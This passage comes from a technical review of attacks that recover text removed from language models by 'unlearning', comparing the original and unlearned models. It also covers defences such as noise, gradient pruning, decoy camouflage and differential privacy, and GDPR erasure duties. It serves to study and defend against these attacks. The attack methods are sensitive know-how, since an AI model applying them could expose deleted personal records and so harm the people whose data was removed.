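| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing methods fail to make models forget. The retrained model's result weakens this conclusion. That model never saw the removed answers but still scores 0.622 with 128 attempts, so it must be guessing many of them correctly. The difference between NPO's score and the retrained model's is a better estimate of what NPO failed to remove, and it grows from 0.04 with one attempt to 0.12 with 128.

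Their MUSE examples include a similar case. One question is which number replaced 666 as the route number of a bus to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model also produced the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the story appeared elsewhere in its training data.

RULE has the opposite problem, scoring far below a model that was never trained on the answers. It must therefore be avoiding correct answers that such a model would sometimes give by chance. If a question has only a few plausible answers and the unlearned model never gives one of them, that absence could suggest that the missing answer is correct.

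The measure also depends on how the program samples. A common setting, top-p, restricts each choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*. With *p* at 0.2, this is often a single token, so the answers are nearly identical and leak@k barely rises on TOFU. The high figures in the table come from unrestricted sampling.

Like the best-match scoring in *TRACE*, leak@k picks the best of many outputs using the true answer, which an attacker doesn't have. Someone with both models might use the original to choose among the unlearned model's answers, but could also sample from the original directly. The original model's leak@k rises from 0.288 to 0.886 as k grows, which suggests that a single continuation greatly understates what it can reveal, though much of that rise will again be guessing.

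Searching a model's probabilities can also recover information that doesn't appear in its ordinary answers. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* describes a model that gave nonsense when asked for postcodes it was supposed to have forgotten, so it scored 100 per cent on the usual measure of forgetting. When the researchers limited its choices to tokens relevant to a postcode, it produced 97 per cent of the postcodes correctly. Long strings of letters and digits are hard to guess, so this kind of result is much stronger evidence that information survived than a correct genre or birthplace.

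### More training raises recovery but reduces the gain from guidance

The results depend heavily on how much the model was trained on the removed texts. *TRACE* varies this amount for TinyLlama on MUSE, with NPO as the unlearning method. The table gives exact-recovery rates in per cent.

| Passes over the training data | White-box access | Probability access |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.25 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 76.25 | 55.0 |
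| 6 | 83.75 | 57.5 |

Increasing the number of training passes from three to five raised recovery with white-box access by more than half. Most of the main experiments use five, so recovery rates would probably be lower for a developer who stopped at three. The number of unlearning passes made little difference.

Wu and colleagues found that the advantage of guidance over the original model alone shrinks as training continues. This is consistent with the result in *TRACE*, because an attack can recover more in total while the unlearned model contributes less. In the earlier medical note, the original model gave "diabetes" a probability of 0.40 and "asthma" 0.45, so the attacker needed the unlearned model to recover "diabetes". After more training, the original model might give "diabetes" 0.80, and the attacker would recover it from that model alone.

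An attacker without a prefix has to find the few texts that the developer removed among the thousands that the original model may have memorized. More training helps because it increases the difference between the two models on the removed texts. Suppose a ten-token removed text has a perplexity of 16 after unlearning, and further training lowers its perplexity under the original model from 6 to 2. Its contrastive fluency score rises about 45-fold, from 0.035 to 1.58. Further training also lowers the perplexity of retained texts under the original model, but after careful unlearning their perplexity is about the same under both models, so their scores stay low. The attack did better than the perplexity-only baseline at every amount of training tested.

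### How closely the experiments resemble deployed models

Wu and colleagues argue that their two or three passes of fine-tuning are realistic, because a model with much more fine-tuning would generalise badly and one with much less would have little to unlearn. This argument is reasonable for a hospital or company adapting a model to its own records, but weaker for the medical test, where they needed 11 passes.

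Neither *TRACE* nor Wu and colleagues tested the removal of pretraining data. Most pretraining documents should be harder to recover than the texts removed in these experiments, which came from training sets of a few thousand items and were among the last things the model learned. Models typically train on a pretraining document only once or a few times among trillions of words, and later training can weaken whatever they memorised. Passages that appear on many websites are an exception, because a model may memorise them thoroughly.

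Neither study tested a frontier model. The largest model in *TRACE* is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 2023. Larger models generally memorise more, which would help the attacker, but they also tend to have larger vocabularies and far more other text that an attacker could confuse with the target. The results on small models don't show which effect would be stronger.

The experiments also compare models that differ only in what the deletion requires, while a company releasing a new version will often add data, fix faults and adjust the model's behaviour at the same time. The forget sets are mostly random samples, whereas a real request would more often cover many records about one patient or thousands of articles from one newspaper. Neither study used a real request. The RWKU test, which removed descriptions of one public figure at a time, comes closest. Related texts share words,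 which shortens the list the attacker has to search, but they are also harder to tell apart.

Developers often compress a model before release by rounding its weights to fewer bits, but this makes little difference to the recovery rate. *TRACE* rounded the unlearned Llama2-7B to 4 bits, and the exact-recovery rate stayed at 95 per cent. The rounding method, AWQ, normally leaves the embedding table unchanged, which may be why the attacker could still make the word list.

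For a model behind an API, the results depend on what the provider returns. The experiments assume access to the full list of token probabilities, but some services might return only the few most probable tokens. An attacker could still apply the guidance formula to words on both models' lists, and could suspect that a word that dropped off the new list came from the unlearned text. Neither of the two main studies tests attacks with partial lists.

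The evidence is weakest for hazardous knowledge. *TRACE* describes its WMDP test as reconstructing "a long sensitive text", but both main studies used only the benchmark's harmless biology texts. The attacks might work equally well on dangerous passages, since they don't depend on the subject. Even then, reproducing a paragraph from one paper would not show that the attacker had recovered a dangerous ability.

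Reisizadeh and colleagues used WMDP's real questions on biological hazards, but only with the unlearned model. They found that a model unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU) gave more correct answers as they sampled more often. This is weak evidence because each question has four options, and a model choosing at random would pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99 per cent of the time. Their test with free-form answers, graded by a second language model, is more convincing. Under unrestricted sampling, the scores for relevant knowledge rose with the number of samples. After NPO, the model produced only gibberish in that test, so its score of zero reflects damage to the model as much as any forgetting.

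## What can a developer do to prevent recovery?

A developer can change the unlearned model before releasing it, but can't change copies of the original that other people already have. So a defence that changes only the unlearned model can at best reduce recovery to the original-only baseline, which is sometimes high, as it was for Llama2-7B on MUSE. To reduce recovery further, a developer has to act while training the original model or keep the attacker from getting both models.

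### Adding noise

*TRACE* tested noise on TinyLlama, using gradient ascent to unlearn MUSE sentences. At each unlearning step, the researchers capped the gradient's length and added a random vector whose length was a fixed fraction σ of the gradient's. The noise changes every row of the embedding table, so the attacker can no longer find the removed words by checking which rows changed. The researchers adapted the attack by taking the 20% of the vocabulary whose rows changed most, splitting it into two clusters by size of change, and keeping the cluster with the larger changes.

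The recovery method worked well with noise of σ up to 0.1. At 0.2, the highest level tested, only 5.6 per cent of the tokens on the list belonged to the removed sentences, and average recall fell to 0.406, from 0.875 without noise. The noise also weakened the unlearning, lowering the removed sentences' perplexity under the new model from 20.2 to 16.3. This effect looks modest, and a few more unlearning steps might make up for it. The published table has no figures for retained text, where the noise may have done more damage.

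The protection may also be weaker than it looks. At σ = 0.2 the list lacked about 15 per cent of the true tokens, and the search can't build a sentence if any of its tokens is missing. If tokens were missing at random, only about 4 per cent of sentences with 20 different tokens would have every token on the list. An attacker who noticed this could search the whole vocabulary instead. Without noise, that version of the attack reached an average recall of 0.60 on the same model after NPO.

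Wu and colleagues instead retrained Phi-1.5 on MUSE without the forget set, adding random noise to every update. Once the noise scale exceeded 0.4, guidance did little better than the original model alone. But at that noise level, the retrained model was barely better on the retained texts than the public pretrained model, so the developer would have gained almost nothing from fine-tuning it.

### Dropping the smallest gradients

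Gradient pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero at each unlearning step, in the hope that the remaining entries contain less detail about the text. The table gives results from *TRACE* for the same model and dataset.

| Share of gradient entries dropped | Perplexity of removed text | Average recall of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0.875 |
| 80% | 25.7 | 0.875 |
| 90% | 12.8 | 0.864 |
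| 99% | 2.3 | 0.818 |

The attacker's word list stayed perfect at every level. The gradient for a token that does not occur in the text is zero anyway, and a token that does occur gets onto the list if even one entry in its row survives. Dropping 99 per cent of the entries harmed the unlearning far more than the attack, since the new model again assigned high probability to the removed sentences.

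### Training on other text

A developer could also make the comparison noisier by training the new model on extra text. *TRACE* tested this by fine-tuning an unlearned Llama2-7B for two passes on up to 500 retained MUSE texts. The attack recovered less as the number of texts grew, because the extra training added new words to the attacker's list. But the removed texts still had higher perplexity under the new model than under the old one, and the attack still beat the perplexity-only baseline. An attacker can partly compensate by running a wider search.

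Wu and colleagues tried something similar with exact unlearning. While retraining Phi-1.5, they mixed in unrelated text on subjects such as law, physics and economics, up to ten times as much as they had removed. This more than doubled the computation needed for retraining but reduced recovery only slightly, and guidance still did much better than the original model alone. Unrelated text does little to disturb what the original model memorised about each passage, so combining a deletion with a routine update that adds new data would probably not stop this attack.

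### Compressing the released model

Rounding the weights to 4 bits barely hinders *TRACE*. Average recall for Llama2-7B on MUSE fell from 0.958 to 0.951. The researchers also tried Wanda, a compression method that sets the least important weights to zero.

| Share of weights removed | Perplexity of removed text | Average recall of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 0.958 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 0.950 |
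| 30% | 13.6 | 0.849 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 0.639 |

Removing half the weights hindered the attack, but it also made the unlearned text likely again. Unlearning changes the weights only slightly, so heavy compression may erase those changes more easily than it erases what the model memorised in training. A developer who compressed a model this much would have to check again that the unlearning had worked.

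### Defences for image classifiers

Hu and colleagues tested three defences against their image reconstruction, each time after removing a single picture. They measured the difference between the true and recovered pictures with LPIPS, a score designed to match human judgement, and considered a recovered picture too blurred to be useful once its score reached 0.5. The table gives averages over 100 pictures. Accuracy is relative to the undefended unlearned model.

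| Defence | Strength | LPIPS | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise during unlearning | 0.001 | 0.45 | 99% |
| | 0.005 | 0.49 | 93% |
| | 0.007 | 0.47 | 86% |
| Removing the smallest weights | 70% | 0.45 | 96% |
| | 80% | 0.48 | 83% |
| | 90% | 0.56 | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 more pictures | learning rate 0.001 | 0.50 | 117% |
| | learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |
| | learning rate 0.01 | 0.57 | 71% |

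Fine-tuning looks like the best of the three defences against this attack. At a learning rate of 0.005, it blurred the pictures and left the model slightly more accurate than before, probably because the model had 100 more examples to learn from. Hu and colleagues conclude that all three defences make the model much less useful. That is true of removing weights but not of fine-tuning, and adding noise never reached the threshold.

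Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearnShield*, argue that defences borrowed from federated learning fail because they mainly alter the size of the gradient's entries, while the attacker compares directions. Their own method adds a small change *d* to the finished model's weights. If Δ is the difference that unlearning made, they choose *d* to minimise

$$1+\cos(\Delta,\Delta+d)+\lambda_1\lVert d\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert f(x)-f_d(x)\rVert$$

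where *f*(*x*) and *f*<sub>d</sub>(*x*) are the model's outputs on the removed picture without and with the change. The cosine term turns the weight difference away from its true direction, and the next term keeps the change small. The last term protects the unlearning, because an easy way to turn the weight difference is to push the weights back towards the original model.

On small pictures in ten categories, this defence lowered the structural similarity between original and recovered pictures from 0.75 to 0.29, where 1 means identical. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 86.2 per cent, and the computation took less than half a second. Gradient pruning lowered the similarity to 0.56 at the same accuracy. Adding noise lowered it to 0.47, but the noise was strong enough to reduce the classifier to guessing, so we can infer little about milder noise from this comparison.

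Xue and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and looks for a picture that matches the altered weight difference. Similarity rose only to 0.31, but this attacker's method is close to the ordinary attacker's. Since the defence is public, a more determined attacker could apply it to each guess before comparing.

The experiments cover only image classifiers and single deletions. The defence might also work against TULA-DR, which matches directions too. It is unlikely to stop guidance or the score in *TRACE*, because both rely on the models' predictions, and the last term of the formula is designed to preserve the unlearned model's predictions on the removed data.

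### Decoys for model edits

Sun and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack on model editing, which finds the edited subject from the structure of the weight change. Their subspace camouflage mixes the key *k* of the true subject with the key of a decoy, a real but unrelated subject:

$$\tilde{k}=k+\alpha\,\frac{\lVert k\rVert}{\lVert k_{\text{decoy}}\rVert}\,k_{\text{decoy}},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{defence}}=\frac{(\Delta W\,k)\,\tilde{k}^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}}{\tilde{k}^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}$$

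The new update has exactly the same effect on the true subject's key, but an attacker who analyses it finds the mixture instead of that key. In the earlier example, *k* was (2, 1), the desired change was (3, −1), and *C* had 4 and 1 on its diagonal. With a decoy key of (1, −2) and α = 1, the mixture is (3, −1). The update has rows (4.5, −6) and (−1.5, 2), and multiplying it by *C* gives rows that are multiples of (3, −1). The true key and the decoy are equally similar to the mixture, so the attacker can't tell which one the developer edited. However, the new update is about four and a half times as large as the old one, so it can disturb more of the model's other knowledge.

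Sun and colleagues made 100 edits at once to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and recorded where the attacker ranked the true subjects. Without the defence, their average rank was 50.8, close to the 50.5 that a perfect attack would get by placing them in the first 100 positions. With the defence set to α = 5, the average rank was 394 for edits made with MEMIT, and the edits worked as well as before. With α = 7, edits made with another method, AlphaEdit, succeeded only 46 per cent of the time.

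The true subjects' average rank can be a misleading measure of how well the decoys hide them. With α = 1 the average was 149, about what one would expect if the 100 decoys took the first 100 places and the true subjects the next 100. An attacker who suspected this could take the top 200 names, and about half would be true subjects. With α = 5, some true subjects could still rank near the top while others ranked far lower.

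The defence can also harm the decoys, who may be real people. At α = 3 and above, the model made more false statements about them. Sun and colleagues have not established how the defence behaves when a developer makes many rounds of edits, each with new decoys.

### What differential privacy would guarantee

The noise defences in *TRACE* and by Wu and colleagues borrow from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one training record. Suppose two datasets *D* and *D*′ are the same except that one record has different contents. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

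$$P[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

With ε = 1, an attacker who considered two diagnoses equally likely could become at most 73 per cent sure of one of them after studying the model. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97 per cent, so the guarantee gives little protection unless ε is small. Practical methods also allow a tiny probability that the attacker exceeds the limit.

If the developer trains the original model this way and later retrains without the removed record, the guarantee covers both models together. The retrained model depends only on the retained data, which is the same whatever the removed record said, so it adds nothing to what the original model reveals about that record. In the earlier example of a model that publishes the sum of its training data, the first sum would include noise, so subtracting the second sum would give the deleted record plus that noise.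 The two training runs need different random numbers, because otherwise the noise would cancel out and the subtraction would reveal the record exactly.

Approximate unlearning needs its own protection because gradient ascent computes an update from the removed text after training has finished, and the noise added during training does not cover this second use. Even if the original model were perfectly private, a single gradient ascent step without noise would leave the text's gradient in the difference between the two models' weights. The developer would have to make the unlearning differentially private too, and the ε values for training and unlearning would add up.

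DP-SGD, the standard training method, limits the length of each example's gradient so that no single record can move the weights very far. It then adds noise in proportion to that limit. The guarantee depends on both the limit and the noise, and its ε is calculated over all the training steps.

*TRACE* points out that its noise has no such guarantee. The noise vector's length is a fixed fraction of the gradient's, so the amount of noise depends on the removed text. The noise also barely changes the gradient's direction. In a model with a billion weights, a random vector is almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient, so even at σ = 0.2 the cosine similarity between the noisy and true gradients is about 0.98. The noise spoils the word list, but it would barely affect an attack that matches directions.

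In their test, Wu and colleagues added noise too late to protect the removed texts. They added it only to the retrained model, which had never seen those texts, after the original model had trained on them without noise. Even a formal guarantee for the retrained model would protect only the retained texts.

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to one record at a time, so for a patient with ten records ε is ten times as large. The noise it adds generally makes the model less accurate, and the developer has to accept that loss before anyone has asked for a deletion. Neither *TRACE* nor Wu and colleagues trained the original model with differential privacy, so their experiments don't show how much recovery it would prevent or how much accuracy the model would lose.

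### Keeping the two models apart

*TRACE* recommends exposing as few snapshots as possible and strictly controlling access to them. If no copies have left the company, the simplest protection is to delete the original model. This rules out a rollback, but the original is a poor backup anyway because restoring it would put the removed text back into service. A developer could keep the original for a short test period and then delete it, so that the oldest remaining backup is a version with the text already removed. During the test period, different staff could hold the keys to each version.

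Camouflage that hides a developer's edits from attackers also hides them from outside auditors. Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their attack to check that a developer edited only what it claimed, and they want policymakers to consider making edits auditable. But they also prove that someone who looks only at the structure of the weight change can't tell whether a developer has used their camouflage. As a compromise, auditors could test both models on the developer's own computers, without taking copies away.

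When only an API is available, the provider can shut down the old version and stop returning probabilities. Hu and colleagues suggest that image services return only the predicted label, but warn that some existing membership-inference attacks need only that label. For text, an attacker could estimate probabilities by asking for the next word many times. Telling 0.30 from 0.40, as in the earlier medical note, would take a few hundred samples from each model for that one word, which makes recovery much slower but doesn't rule it out. Hu and colleagues also note that an attacker could train copies of both models on the models' answers and compare the copies' weights, though they expect errors in the copies to spoil the result.

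Grouping deletion requests greatly weakens gradient matching but, as shown earlier, does much less against *TRACE* and guidance. For model edits, the effect depends on what the attacker can access. When Sun and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous MEMIT edits to the Llama 3 model from 10 to 100, an attacker who saw only output probabilities found 68 per cent of the edited subjects, down from 96 per cent. An attacker with the weights still found 99 per cent.

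### Erasure law and published weights

Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, such as when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. There are exceptions, including for legal claims. The article was not written with language models in mind, so a central question is whether a model trained on personal data still contains it.

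In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, advises authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board also says that authorities can order a developer to delete a model in some cases.

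An original model that can reproduce a patient's record would probably fail this test, so keeping it as a backup could breach the duty to erase. The test could also affect the unlearned model, because if many people have the old version, comparing the two is arguably a means someone is reasonably likely to use. Assessing the new model alone would then miss part of the risk.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has few options left. Article 17 requires an organisation that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others processing it about the erasure request. The developer could ask download sites to remove the old version and users to delete it, but could not check that they had. Publishing the unlearned model would give new users a version without the person's data, but it would also give anyone who kept the old file the second model they need for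 a comparison.
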